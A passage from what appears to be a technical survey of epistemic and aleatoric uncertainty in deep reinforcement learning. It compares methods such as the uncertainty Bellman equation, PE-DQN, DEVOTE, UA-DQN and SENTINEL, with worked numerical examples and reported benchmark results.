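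Returns are numbers, and both their distances and the shape of their distribution can matter. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) derives measures from the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a predicted cumulative distribution with an observed number. If $F_\theta(z)$ is the probability of a return no greater than $z$ under weight sample $\theta$, the matching epistemic measure is

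$$\int \mathrm{var}_\theta\big(F_\theta(z)\big)\,dz.$$

Suppose distribution A gives equal probability to returns of −1, 0 and 1, and distribution B gives equal probability to −10, 0 and 10. Both means are 0, so the variance of the means is 0. The integrated squared difference between each distribution's CDF and the CDF of their equal mixture averages 0.5 points. If B's returns are −100, 0 and 100 instead, this average rises to 5.5 points, while mutual information stays at 0.67 bits.

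## Carrying uncertainty back through time

The variance split compares the networks' predictions for one state and action, so it depends on what they have learned to predict there. Networks trained on fixed labels should agree about an input once they have seen many labels for it. With bootstrapped targets, an agent may have learned exactly what happens in the next step but not what happens ten steps later. If an agent has walked down a corridor a thousand times without opening the door at the end, its estimate of the value of walking down the corridor should still be uncertain, or it will have no reason to go back and try the door.

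### Separate and shared targets

For example, a policy might pass through three states and open a door in the last one. The agent has made the first two moves many times, and they always succeed and give no reward. It has never opened the door, and the reward for opening it has a posterior standard deviation of 2. The discount factor is 0.9.

Suppose two networks predict 3 and 7 for the door, each 2 points from their mean. With separate targets, each network bootstraps from its own prediction, as in Bootstrapped DQN. The predictions converge to 2.7 and 6.3 at the second state and to 2.43 and 5.67 at the first, so only discounting reduces the disagreement.

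With a shared target, both networks train toward 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 at the second state and 4.05 at the first. After enough visits, both fit these numbers and no disagreement remains.

| Standard deviation across networks | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate targets | 1.62 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| Shared target | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

Zanger and colleagues point out that disagreement under a shared target measures error relative to that target, which may itself be wrong, rather than to the true return. Clements and colleagues say that their own epistemic estimate is of this one-step kind. Such an estimate can show that an action is worth trying once the agent reaches the state where it is available, but it gives the agent no reason to go to that state.

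### The uncertainty Bellman equation

Instead of relying on separate targets, an agent can estimate uncertainty locally and then pass it back from state to state, much as it does with rewards. O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues (2017), in *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration*, derived a rule for doing so. They start from a posterior over models of the environment. Each model drawn from it has its own mean rewards $\hat\mu$ and transition probabilities $\hat P$, and therefore its own Q-values for a fixed policy $\pi$:

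$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat\mu(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} \hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi(a'\mid s')\,\hat Q(s',a').$$

If the next state and action are certain, the sum has only one term. Suppose also that what the agent does not know about this step is independent of what it does not know about later ones. The variances then add:

$$\mathrm{var}\,\hat Q(s,a) = \mathrm{var}\,\hat\mu(s,a) + \gamma^2\,\mathrm{var}\,\hat Q(s',a').$$

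In the corridor, this gives variances of 4, 3.24 and 2.62, working back from the door. The last is the square of 1.62, so the equation gives the same result as separate targets.

When an action can lead to several states, O'Donoghue and colleagues use the fact that the variance of an average is at most the average of the variances. Uncertain transition probabilities add another term, which they bound using $Q_{\max}$, the largest absolute value that a Q-value can take. The result is the uncertainty Bellman equation,

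$$u(s,a) = \nu(s,a) + \gamma^2 \sum_{s',a'} \mathbb{E}\big[\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big]\,\pi(a'\mid s')\,u(s',a'),$$

with the local uncertainty

$$\nu(s,a) = \mathrm{var}\,\hat\mu(s,a) + Q_{\max}^2 \sum_{s'} \frac{\mathrm{var}\,\hat P(s'\mid s,a)}{\mathbb{E}\big[\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big]}.$$

The proof works backward from the end of an episode to show that $u$ is never smaller than the posterior variance of the Q-value. In the three-way split, $u$ bounds $V_{\text{mean}}$ but not the interaction term. The bound applies to one fixed policy, whereas a learning agent keeps changing its policy.

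#### Why variances and not standard deviations

Many exploration methods add a bonus proportional to a standard deviation at every step, which overstates the uncertainty of long paths. O'Donoghue and colleagues compare an action that pays one uncertain reward with an action that leads through $H$ states, each with an independent reward of variance $\sigma^2/H$. After $n$ tries of each action, both values have posterior variance $\sigma^2/n$. Adding up the standard deviations gives $\sigma/\sqrt n$ for the single reward but $\sigma\sqrt{H/n}$ for the chain. With ten states, the chain looks 3.2 times as uncertain as it is, and the agent has to try it ten times as often before the two bonuses match. In a simulation with ten states and 500 random seeds, where the chain was the worse choice, an agent using such bonuses took much longer to abandon it than one using the uncertainty Bellman equation.

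### From a bound to an exact equation

The bound can be very loose. Suppose an action leads to one of two states, Q-values lie between −10 and 10, and the prior over the transition probability is flat. After ten tries, the transition term still adds 7.7 to the variance, even if both states are known to have the same value. Zhou and others removed this problem in 2020 by replacing $Q_{\max}$ with the mean values of the next states. When those means are equal, uncertainty about which state comes next adds nothing to the variance.

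Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions*, went further and found a local term that makes the equation exact. The derivation can use the law of total variance twice. Draw a model from the posterior, then draw a next state from that model, and consider the variance of the next state's value. Splitting by model gives

$$\mathrm{var}_p\big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}[V_p(s')]\big) + \mathbb{E}_p\big[\mathrm{var}_{s'\sim p}(V_p(s'))\big],$$

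where $V_p(s')$ is the value of the next state under model $p$. Splitting by next state gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\bar p}\big[U(s')\big] + \mathrm{var}_{s'\sim\bar p}\big(\bar V(s')\big),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average transition probability, $\bar V$ the average value and $U$ the posterior variance of the value. The two expressions are equal. With known rewards, $U(s)$ is $\gamma^2$ times the first term of the first expression, so

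$$U(s) = \gamma^2\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\bar p}\big[U(s')\big] + \mathrm{var}_{s'\sim\bar p}\big(\bar V(s')\big) - \mathbb{E}_p\big[\mathrm{var}_{s'\sim p}(V_p(s'))\big]\Big).$$

The last two terms together are the local uncertainty, which can be negative. Suppose an action leads with equal, known probability to two states whose values have the same mean and independent errors of variance 4. Ignoring the discount, the earlier bounds give a variance of at least 4. The true variance is 2, because independent errors partly cancel when averaged, and the exact equation gives this value with a local term of −2. In a small example with four possible models, Luis and colleagues found an exact variance of 15.7, compared with 21.3 for the bound of Zhou and others. The bound equals the exact variance when both the transitions and the policy are deterministic.

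#### What happens when states repeat

All of these results assume that the agent never visits the same state twice in an episode. Suppose a state leads back to itself forever and gives the same unknown reward each time, with posterior variance 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the state's value is ten times that reward, so the variance of the value is 100. The uncertainty Bellman equation gives $1/(1-0.81)$, or about 5.3. This is meant to be an upper bound, but it is 19 times too low because the equation treats an error that repeats at every step as an independent error each time. Giving each network its own targets produces the right variance here, because each network repeats its own error.

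The usual way to remove the loops is to make a separate copy of each state for every time step, but this restores the guarantee only if the agent also learns about each copy separately. If the copies share one unknown reward, their errors are still correlated. A neural network also correlates errors, even without loops, because all states share its weights.

This affects how to interpret the experiments of Luis and colleagues, who compared their equation with the variance across an ensemble of Q-functions, each solved exactly in its own sampled model. Their equation led to the lowest regret (the reward lost by not acting optimally) in a grid of seven connected rooms, where the agent can return to a state. They attribute the ensemble's slower learning to its larger variance estimates. But apart from sampling noise, the ensemble's variance is the correct posterior variance, with or without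 loops. The smaller estimates from their equation may have suited the task better without being more accurate.

### Learning the equation with a neural network

O'Donoghue and colleagues added a second output to DQN that learns $u$. Its bootstrapped target is the local uncertainty, computed from a Bayesian last layer, plus $\gamma^2$ times the output's own prediction for the next state. The agent then adds random noise to each Q-value in proportion to $\sqrt u$ and takes the action with the highest result. They call this method a heuristic because it breaks most of the assumptions behind the proof.

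The experiments used 57 Atari games with three seeds per game. One version of the method passes uncertainty back one step per update, and the other up to 150 steps. A control agent used the same local uncertainty but added its square root to the reward, so standard deviations accumulated across steps.

| Agent | Median score (human = 100) | Games above human level |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79 | 21 |
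| DQN with reward bonus | 77 | 24 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation, 1 step | 95 | 26 |
| Uncertainty Bellman equation, 150 steps | 126 | 35 |

The 150-step version beat DQN in 49 games. Its lead over the one-step version suggests that it matters in practice how quickly uncertainty reaches earlier states. The comparison with the reward-bonus agent is harder to interpret because that agent also took occasional random actions.

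The more exact local terms are harder to learn. In a follow-up, *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) report that the local uncertainty of Zhou and others was often only about 0.001 in continuous control tasks. This term depends on how much the average value changes between possible next states, so it can be tiny even when the individual networks disagree widely. They therefore used the variance of the networks' Q-values as the local term. This makes training easier but counts the same uncertainty again at every step, because each network already bootstraps from its own predictions. In the corridor, it would give a variance of 6.4 at the first state instead of 2.6.

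### Diverse Projection Ensembles

Zanger and colleagues combine a shared target with a separately learned bonus. Their agent, PE-DQN, has four networks, some predicting C51's fixed return values and others predicting quantiles. Mixing the two types should keep the networks apart in unfamiliar states. Each training step works as follows:

1. Average the networks' return distributions for the next state into a single mixture, and pick the action with the highest mean.
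2. Discount the mixture and add the reward to get one target distribution.
3. Project this target onto each network's representation, and train each network toward its own projection.
4. Measure the remaining disagreement $w(s,a)$ as the average 1-Wasserstein distance between pairs of networks.
5. Train a further network $b$ toward $w(s,a) + \gamma\,b(s',a')$.

The agent chooses the action that maximizes mean return plus a multiple of $b$. In the corridor, the networks' predictions for the door, 3 and 7, differ by 4. The networks agree at the two earlier states because they share a target, so $w$ is zero there. The bonus restores the lost uncertainty, since $b$ is 3.6 at the second state and 3.24 at the first.

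The justification for the bonus is an inequality that bounds the distance between the current estimate and the distribution that repeated updates would converge to. This distance is at most the one-step error plus a discounted multiple of the expected distance at the next state. Unlike the uncertainty Bellman equation, the inequality applies to whole distributions and does not need a posterior. But the agent cannot observe the one-step error, so it uses the disagreement between networks instead, which misses any error they all make. The bonus also adds distances instead of variances, so it exaggerates the uncertainty of long paths, as summing standard deviations does.

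The disagreement can also persist with experience. If a return is certain and lies midway between two of C51's fixed values, which are 0.4 apart, C51 spreads it across both and a quantile network does not. Their predictions stay 0.2 apart however much data they are trained on. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this gap can accumulate to 20 in the bonus, which can change which action looks best unless the bonus is equally high everywhere. Zanger and colleagues acknowledge this leftover error and show that more fixed values and quantiles reduce it.

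On bsuite, a collection of 468 small test environments, PE-DQN did better on exploration than agents with ensembles of 20 networks and improved on them in several other categories. On the chain task, with grids of up to 100 by 100, 10,000 episodes and ten seeds, it roughly halved the median number of episodes without a reward. In a 3D maze built on the game *Doom*, where the agent sees only the view in front of it, PE-DQN was the only agent to find the goal with all ten seeds in all three versions of the task.

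In two further experiments on the chain task, changing the ensemble made exploration worse. Ensembles with only one type of representation explored less well, which supports mixing types. A version that trained the networks independently and used their disagreement directly also explored less well. That version removed both the shared target and the learned bonus, so the experiment does not show which of the two helped. It also estimated the spread from only four networks, so it does not show whether a large ensemble with separate targets would do worse.

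### DEVOTE: three ways for an epistemic value function to fail

Diaz-Bone and colleagues studied why networks that estimate both a value and its epistemic uncertainty behave inconsistently. They found separate problems in representing the uncertainty, propagating it and optimizing a policy that seeks it out. Their September 2026 algorithm, DEVOTE, includes a fix for each.

Its random cosine priors address the representation problem by keeping their spread between clusters of data. On eight standard regression data sets, the researchers withheld the middle third of one input's range. They measured how well the uncertainty separated badly predicted points in this gap from familiar points, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also measured how closely the uncertainty tracked the size of the errors.

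| Ensemble | Detecting bad predictions in the gap | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled data, no prior | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Ordinary random priors | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Cosine priors, length scale 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 |
| Cosine priors, length scale 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 |

The cosine priors were better than plain resampling at flagging the gap but worse at ranking errors by size. A shorter length scale improved detection but slightly weakened the correlation.

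#### Separating the prior from the reward

The propagation problem arises when each network has a fixed prior $g_k$ and bootstraps from its own predictions. The trainable part then has to learn from an altered reward,

$$r + \gamma\,g_k(s',a') - g_k(s,a).$$

This is harmless in a table, because the prior terms along any path cancel except for the one at the start. But a neural network has to fit them all. If prior values at neighbouring states are independent with variance 1, they add a variance of almost 2 to each reward at DEVOTE's discount of 0.998.

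DEVOTE's remedy, temporal uncertainty difference (TUD) learning, splits the prediction into parts that train separately. A base network learns the mean value from rewards alone. A corrector $c_k$ learns to cancel the prior in visited states, leaving a remainder $e_k = c_k + g_k$ that should be near zero there. A third network, $h_k$, carries future remainders back by training toward

$$\gamma\big(e_k(s',a') + h_k(s',a')\big).$$

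In the corridor, a remainder with a standard deviation of 2 at the door produces standard deviations of 1.8 at the second state and 1.62 at the first, the same as with ordinary separate targets.

To test this, Diaz-Bone and colleagues froze a policy for balancing a pole on a cart and compared the learned values with averages over simulated runs. With TUD learning, uncertainty was low in states the policy often visited and higher elsewhere, whereas with ordinary training it was almost uniform. On a simulated running cheetah, TUD learning improved both detection and the correlation between uncertainty and error only at length scales of 2.5 or more. Both methods still predicted some values badly in rarely visited states.

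The final algorithm differs only in propagating the absolute value of $e_k$, so positive and negative remainders along a path no longer cancel. Over ten unfamiliar steps with independent, normally distributed remainders of standard deviation 1, ignoring discounting, the signed sum has a standard deviation of 3.2, while the absolute values add up to 8.0 on average. By the reasoning behind the uncertainty Bellman equation, the sum of absolute values is a worse estimate of uncertainty, but using it led to better exploration in the maze and cheetah tasks.

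DEVOTE's signal also differs from a posterior variance because the corrector's target contains no reward. The corrector can therefore cancel the prior after a few visits, no matter how noisy the rewards are. After two pulls of the gambling machine, the mean payout still has a posterior variance of 5, but DEVOTE's remainder may already be close to zero. The signal mainly measures how far the agent is from states and actions it has tried.

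#### Keeping up with a moving objective

As the agent explores a region, its uncertainty there disappears and it has to explore elsewhere. After long training, networks can lose their ability to adapt to such changes. DEVOTE counters this by periodically mixing the weights of $h_k$ and of the exploration policy with new random weights, by default in equal parts every 250,000 steps. In example runs in a U-shaped maze, an agent with resets had moved into the second corridor after 500,000 steps, while one without them was still in the first. Stronger resets increased coverage and reduced the share of nearly inactive units in the network. Inactive units don't fully explain the poor exploration, because a moderate reset removed almost all of them and the agent still explored too little.

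With five seeds per task and no rewards, DEVOTE covered more of a spiral maze and of the cheetah's range of velocities than any of four other methods, and matched the best of them on a 50 by 50 version of the chain task. It also earned the highest return on two tasks with misleading intermediate rewards, in which a simulated ant has to go around a wall and a robot arm has to carry a cube to a target. These comparisons probably overstate DEVOTE's advantage somewhat, because the length scale of its prior was chosen for each environment after a preliminary search over four values. The best value was 1 for the maze and 7.5 for the cheetah, and the wrong choice reduced coverage considerably in both. All the continuous tasks gave the agent positions and velocities directly, so none of them tests the cosine priors on images.

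## Acting on the two estimates

Epistemic uncertainty is usually a reason for an agent to try an action, because it will learn from the result. Aleatoric uncertainty is a reason to avoid an action if the user wants dependable returns, but it doesn't count against the action if only the average return matters. An agent that seeks aleatoric uncertainty and avoids epistemic uncertainty makes mistakes that more data does not correct.

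### Sampling from the wrong distribution

Many agents explore by Thompson sampling. They draw one plausible value function from the posterior and take the action that is best under it, so they occasionally try actions that might be the best. As data accumulate, the draws become more alike and the exploration stops.

A predicted return distribution is also something an agent can draw from. Osband and colleagues show that using it for Thompson sampling fails even when the agent knows everything about its environment. In their example, one action pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the other always pays $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is less than one half. An agent that knows these odds has no epistemic uncertainty, so correct Thompson sampling always picks the second action. If the agent draws from the return distributions instead, the risky action produces a 1 half the time, which beats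 $1-\epsilon$. The expected regret after $T$ steps is then at least

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}-\epsilon\right)T.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the agent loses 200 points in 1,000 steps and 20,000 in 100,000 steps. The loss grows with the number of risky actions. If there are a hundred actions that each pay 1 with probability 0.1, at least one draw is almost certain to be a 1, so the agent earns 0.1 per step when it could have earned 0.9.

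Osband and colleagues warn that the opposite mistake, using the epistemic estimate to measure risk, can be equally damaging if the agent's goal depends on risk. After 1,000 pulls of the gambling machine that pays 10 points or nothing, the epistemic standard deviation is only 0.16 points, but each payout still lands 5 points away from the mean. An agent that used the epistemic estimate would therefore treat the machine as almost risk-free. Charpentier and colleagues later compared the two kinds of sampling experimentally.

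An agent can also explore by adding a bonus for uncertainty instead of sampling. On the chain task, Osband and colleagues tried a bonus proportional to $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$, where $N(s)$ is the true number of visits to a state. They found that no bonus size matched Thompson sampling with an ensemble and random priors. They suggest that bonus methods pass uncertainty back inefficiently over many steps, the same problem that arises from adding up standard deviations.

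### How UA-DQN chooses an action

UA-DQN, the agent of Clements and colleagues, gives each estimate its own job. For every action, the agent goes through four steps:

1. Average the value network's quantiles to get the mean return $\mu$.
2. Use two other networks, the weight samples, to estimate the aleatoric standard deviation $\tilde\sigma_{\text{aleatoric}}$ and the epistemic variance $\tilde\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}}$.
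3. Subtract a risk penalty, so that $\mu$ becomes $\mu - \lambda\tilde\sigma_{\text{aleatoric}}$.
4. Draw a score from a normal distribution with this mean and variance $\beta\tilde\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}}$.

It then takes the action with the highest score. Here $\lambda$ sets how much the agent dislikes risk and $\beta$ how much it explores.

Suppose action A has a mean return of 10 and an aleatoric standard deviation of 6, and action B has a mean of 8 and an aleatoric standard deviation of 1. The agent has tried A more often, so the epistemic standard deviation is 1 for A and 3 for B. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the penalized means are 7 and 7.5. With $\beta = 0.2$, the difference between the two scores has a variance of $0.2 \times (1 + 9) = 2$, and B scores higher 64% of the time. The table also shows the result after more data have cut both epistemic standard deviations to a tenth of these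 values, with the other estimates unchanged.

| Rule | Chance of choosing B, little data | Chance of choosing B, more data |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, $\lambda = 0$ | 8% | practically 0 |
| Risk-averse, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 64% | 99.98% |
| Risk-averse, with the two estimates swapped | 14% | 22% |

The first two agents settle on different actions. The agent with swapped estimates never settles on one, because the variance of its draws comes from the environment.

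UA-DQN makes new draws at every step, whereas Bootstrapped DQN follows one network for a whole episode. If reaching a reward takes ten exploratory choices in a row and each has a 30% chance, the UA-DQN agent makes all ten in about 6 out of a million attempts. The epistemic estimate also covers only one step, so neither the sampling nor the estimate encourages the persistent exploration that the chain task requires.

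The risk penalty is uncertain when data are scarce. Strict Thompson sampling would compute both the mean and the penalty from one weight sample, whereas UA-DQN subtracts a single estimate of the penalty. UA-DQN's epistemic variance still includes the interaction term, so differences in the shape of the return distribution across weight samples make the agent explore.

### The cliff grid

Clements and colleagues first tested the rule in a grid of two rows and five columns, where the agent must reach a goal without falling off a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for every step and gains 10 for reaching the goal. On the ledge, a gust of wind knocks the agent off with probability 5%, which restarts the environment. The route along the ledge has an expected return of 4.8, and the safe route always returns 4.

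These numbers fit a direct route of four steps with three windy tiles and a detour of six steps. On that reading, the agent falls in 14% of attempts on the direct route, and the return has a standard deviation of about 2.8. A penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$ lowers the direct route's value to about 3.5, below the detour's 4. Any $\lambda$ above roughly 0.31 makes the detour preferable.

The experiment compared four agents over 30 training seeds. They differed only in how they selected actions:

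- QR-DQN with occasional random actions fell most often, because it both took the ledge and sometimes stepped off it at random.
- UA-DQN with $\lambda = 0$ also took the ledge, but it fell only because of the wind.
- UA-DQN with $\lambda = 0.5$ and the variance of one set of quantiles as its aleatoric estimate learned the safe route, but slowly.
- UA-DQN with $\lambda = 0.5$ and the covariance of two networks learned the safe route sooner and fell least.

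Clements and colleagues attribute the difference between the last two agents to bias in the single-network estimate. This is plausible, because a route the agent has rarely tried can look risky only because its quantiles are untrained. The penalty then discourages the agent from taking a route that would turn out to be safe.

All four agents compute their bootstrapped targets as if the next action will be the one with the highest mean, even if the agent will avoid that action as too risky. This does no harm here, because the safe route also has the highest mean once the agent has stepped away from the ledge. In a larger environment, a risk-averse agent could judge actions by the returns of a policy it does not follow.

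### MinAtar tests only half of the rule

The second experiment used MinAtar, a set of five simplified Atari games. Clements and colleagues trained UA-DQN, DQN, QR-DQN and a Bootstrapped DQN with ten heads for 5 million steps, with ten seeds each. They report that QR-DQN beat the other two baselines and that UA-DQN significantly outperformed QR-DQN. They chose the exploration settings on Breakout and reused them on the other four games, so Breakout is a less independent test than the others.

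UA-DQN ran with $\lambda = 0$ in these games, which turned off the aleatoric penalty. The scores therefore don't show whether separating the two uncertainties helps. The evidence that the covariance estimator improves decisions comes from the ten-cell grid.

At the end of training, UA-DQN still chose an action other than the one with the highest estimated value 10–20% of the time. QR-DQN did worse when it explored more at random, so the authors infer that UA-DQN used its epistemic estimate to choose good moments to explore. A simpler explanation is that adding noise to the values mostly changes the choice when two actions have similar values, and a mistake then loses little return. Noise of a fixed size would have the same advantage, but the experiment didn't include an agent that used it.

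UA-DQN did less well in a later rerun by Rajakrishnan, Desell and colleagues (2026), reported in *Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning*. They trained it on the same games for 2.5 million steps with ten seeds and compared it with CEQR-DQN, in which a single network outputs the parameters of a distribution over possible means and variances. UA-DQN had the higher average reward on Freeway (57 against 51) and slightly on Breakout (15 against 13), but it was far behind on Asterix (15 against 34), Seaquest (8 against 20) and Space Invaders (78 against 222). The two agents differ in their losses as well as their uncertainty estimates, so the gap does not show that UA-DQN's estimates are worse. The results do show that UA-DQN's lead over older baselines does not extend to all uncertainty-aware agents.

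### Information-directed sampling

An agent that cares only about average reward can still use the aleatoric estimate, because noise determines how much it learns from one trial. Osband and colleagues had found it unclear what such an agent gains from modelling the return distribution, and this is one answer. Information-directed sampling, which Russo and Van Roy proposed in 2014 and Nikolov and others applied to deep reinforcement learning in 2019, weighs the cost of an action against the information it brings. It minimizes the ratio

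$$\frac{(\text{expected regret})^2}{\text{information gain}}.$$

For normally distributed beliefs and noise, a suitable measure of information gain is

$$I(a) = \log\left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{epistemic}}(a)}{\sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}}(a)}\right).$$

A cautious estimate of the regret of action $a$ is the highest plausible value of any action minus the lowest plausible value of $a$. If we count values within one epistemic standard deviation of the mean as plausible, the highest plausible value in the example with actions A and B is 11. The lowest is 9 for A and 5 for B, so the estimated regret is 2 for A and 6 for B.

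| Action | Regret | Information gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.027 | 146 |
| B | 6 | 2.30 | 15.6 |
| B, if its returns were as noisy as A's | 6 | 0.22 | 161 |

The agent picks B, although A looks better on average, because a single trial of B resolves much of the uncertainty. If B's returns were as noisy as A's, the agent would pick A. The noise makes learning harder here, and the agent applies no penalty for risk.

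The rule can also explore for too long. If B's mean stays at 8, the agent picks B about 13 times in a row. By then B's epistemic standard deviation is below 0.3, so B has almost no chance of matching A's estimated mean of 10. The agent keeps picking B because A's returns are so noisy that trying A appears to give it no information.

Clements and colleagues object that Nikolov and others take their two estimates from different frameworks and use the variance of one learned distribution for the noise, which mixes in epistemic uncertainty on unfamiliar states. The formula then treats an unfamiliar action as noisy and less worth trying, just when the agent would learn most from it. In *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Exploration*, Malekzadeh, Hou and Plataniotis (2023) object that information-directed methods are impractical for large problems because they require a learned model of the environment's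 transitions. However, the ratio above requires only a mean and two variances for each action, which an ensemble of quantile networks can supply without such a model.

### SENTINEL and composite risk

Some agents treat both uncertainties as risks. In *SENTINEL*, Eriksson, Basu and colleagues (2022) use an ensemble of C51 networks and apply a risk measure twice. The agent first computes the CVaR of the return under each network, then the CVaR of those results across networks. The paper calls this composite risk and compares it with an additive version, which averages the networks' CVaRs.

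Suppose four networks predict that the worst quarter of returns from one action will average 6, 5, 4 and 1. For another action, all four predict 3. The additive score averages all four predictions, so it ranks the first action higher, at 4 against 3. A composite score that averages only the worse half of the predictions ranks the first action lower, at 2.5 against 3. Eriksson and colleagues prove that the additive score is a special case of composite risk, with risk neutrality toward epistemic uncertainty.

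SENTINEL was tested with four networks on a simulated five-lane highway with ten other vehicles. The table gives averages over 20 runs of 100,000 steps.

| Agent | Return | Worst quarter of returns | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UA-DQN | 24.5 | 16.9 | 1,061 |
| C51, risk-neutral | 26.0 | 19.5 | 840 |
| SENTINEL, risk-neutral | 26.6 | 20.9 | 617 |
| SENTINEL, additive risk | 26.8 | 21.5 | 646 |
| SENTINEL, composite risk | 27.4 | 24.2 | 341 |

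Among the three versions of SENTINEL, additive risk did not reduce crashes compared with the risk-neutral version (the standard errors are 128 and 100), while composite risk nearly halved them. Caution about what the networks disagree on seems to have mattered more than caution about noise alone. Composite risk also raised the average return, because the task's reward already penalizes unsafe driving.

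UA-DQN's poor result is weaker evidence against separating the two uncertainties. Even the risk-neutral C51 agent crashed less often than UA-DQN, so much of the gap probably comes from the underlying learning algorithm. Eriksson and colleagues also describe UA-DQN's approach as a weighted sum of the two variances, but the published action rule uses epistemic variance only to widen the distribution it samples from.

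Composite risk also has drawbacks. If both levels use the worst quarter, the score depends on about a sixteenth of the predicted outcomes, and with four equally weighted networks the upper level is just the minimum across the networks. According to the paper's text, SENTINEL also gives less weight to networks far from the ensemble's average, though the printed formula has the opposite sign. Reducing their weight protects the score from outliers but removes some of the disagreement it is supposed to measure. An agent that always avoids disagreement also has little reason to try anything new. Dense traffic supplies plenty of experience anyway, but in an environment with rare rewards the agent might never find one.

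### A single belief-weighted distribution

Malekzadeh and colleagues combine the uncertainties inside the return distribution. Their network represents returns as a mixture of five Gaussians and treats the parameters of the mixture as uncertain. A set of ten weighted points represents the belief about those parameters, and the network uses the moments of this belief (the averages of its powers) to produce one return distribution $Z$. The agent then takes the action that maximizes

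$$\mathbb{E}[Z(s,a)] - \mathrm{var}(Z(s,a)).$$

They argue against adding the two uncertainties because only one of them shrinks, so an agent that seeks out the sum ends up seeking noise, as in the example of Osband and colleagues. This is a good reason not to use the sum as a bonus. But their own rule subtracts a variance that reflects both kinds of uncertainty, so it gives the agent no incentive to visit a state because it is unfamiliar. Any exploration has to come from errors in the estimates or from high predicted returns.

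Subtracting a variance from a mean also makes the agent's choice depend on the units of reward. If the total variance is 37 for action A and 10 for action B, the scores are −27 and −2, and the agent picks B. If the designer divides all rewards by 20, the scores become 0.41 and 0.38, and the agent picks A. UA-DQN avoids this problem because a standard deviation has the same units as a return.

Malekzadeh and colleagues tested their method on two Atari games with sparse rewards and on a driving simulator, with ten seeds each. It earned more reward than an agent that used only epistemic uncertainty, one that used only aleatoric uncertainty, and one that used a sum of the two. The epistemic agent did especially badly at driving, which supports the view that exploration alone is not enough when noise is dangerous. The four agents also represent returns differently, so the comparison does not isolate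 the effect of the action rule.

### Choosing what to replay

The agent can also use the two estimates to choose which stored transitions to learn from. Prioritized experience replay normally favours transitions with a large temporal-difference error, the gap between a prediction and its bootstrapped target. A noisy reward keeps producing large errors after the agent has learned its mean, so the agent keeps replaying transitions it can no longer learn from.

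*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* instead ranks transitions by information gain. Suppose the agent's belief about a mean has variance $E$ and a new observation has noise variance $A$. The belief's variance after the observation is $EA/(E+A)$, and its entropy falls by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(1+\frac{E}{A}\right).$$

In this priority, $E$ is the epistemic estimate and $A$ is the aleatoric estimate. The paper reports that using $E$ alone did not work well in practice, because a large epistemic uncertainty can still be slow to reduce.

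One of its tests has five slot machines with the same mean payout of 2 and standard deviations from 0.1 to 2.1. If the agent is equally unsure of every mean, with $E = 0.25$, information gain gives the steadiest machine a priority of 1.63 and the noisiest 0.03. Temporal-difference error ranks the noisiest machine highest even after the estimated means are accurate, when the average error is 1.68 on that machine and 0.08 on the steadiest. Prioritizing by information gain led to more accurate estimates than using temporal-difference error or visit counts. It did about as well as ranking machines by the true error in their estimated means, which a real agent cannot observe.

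The paper's epistemic estimate includes the squared distance to the target. Once the mean is accurate, this squared distance averages $A$ at any noise level, so the ratio stays near 1 for every machine and replay becomes close to uniform. This depends on a good aleatoric estimate, because one that is too low makes a noisy transition look informative.

On 57 Atari games, an ensemble of ten quantile networks with these priorities had a higher median score throughout training than the same ensemble with error-based priorities. The comparison is cleaner than most in this area because only the priority differed, but it used just three seeds. The agent still explored by taking occasional random actions, so the improvement came from which experiences it replayed.

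Rajakrishnan and colleagues use epistemic uncertainty alone. Their agent stores a second copy of a transition if its reward is positive and its epistemic uncertainty exceeds a threshold that decays during training. The agent builds on CEQR-DQN and outscored it on Breakout (20–23 against 13), Seaquest (22–28 against 20) and Space Invaders (238–258 against 222). The ranges cover two settings. The two agents scored about the same on Asterix and Freeway. Some of the gain may come from replaying rewarding transitions more often, which the study did not test by duplicating them regardless of uncertainty.

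### Why offline learning reverses the sign

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed data set and cannot try new actions, so epistemic uncertainty becomes a reason to avoid an action. Suppose ten actions are missing from the data, all have a true value of 0, and the network's errors have a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 3.1 on average. An online agent would try that action, receive less than it expected and lower the estimate, but an offline agent never gets this correction. Bootstrapping then spreads the overestimate to the values of earlier states.

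The usual remedy is to learn from a pessimistic target. SAC-N, an offline version of the soft actor-critic algorithm, trains a policy network together with $N$ Q-networks. Leaving out a term that rewards random behaviour, its target is

$$y = r + \gamma \min_i Q_i(s',a').$$

In the earlier corridor example, two networks predict 3 and 7 for the unopened door. The pessimistic target is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 one state before the door and 2.43 two states before it. Both networks learn the same targets, so their predictions for the earlier states converge, but those states still get lower values because of the uncertainty about the door.

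Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that taking a separate minimum for each action is too pessimistic. Suppose one network gives two actions the values 6 and 2, another gives them 2 and 6, and the policy picks each action half the time. SAC-N combines the two minimums and values the state at 2, but both networks agree that this policy would earn 4 on average. The paper's method, Epistemic Robust Soft Actor-Critic (ERSAC), replaces the separate minimums with a set $\mathcal U(s')$ of plausible value vectors, each with one entry per action:

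$$y = r + \gamma \min_{q \in \mathcal U(s')} \sum_{a'} \pi(a'\mid s')\,q(a').$$

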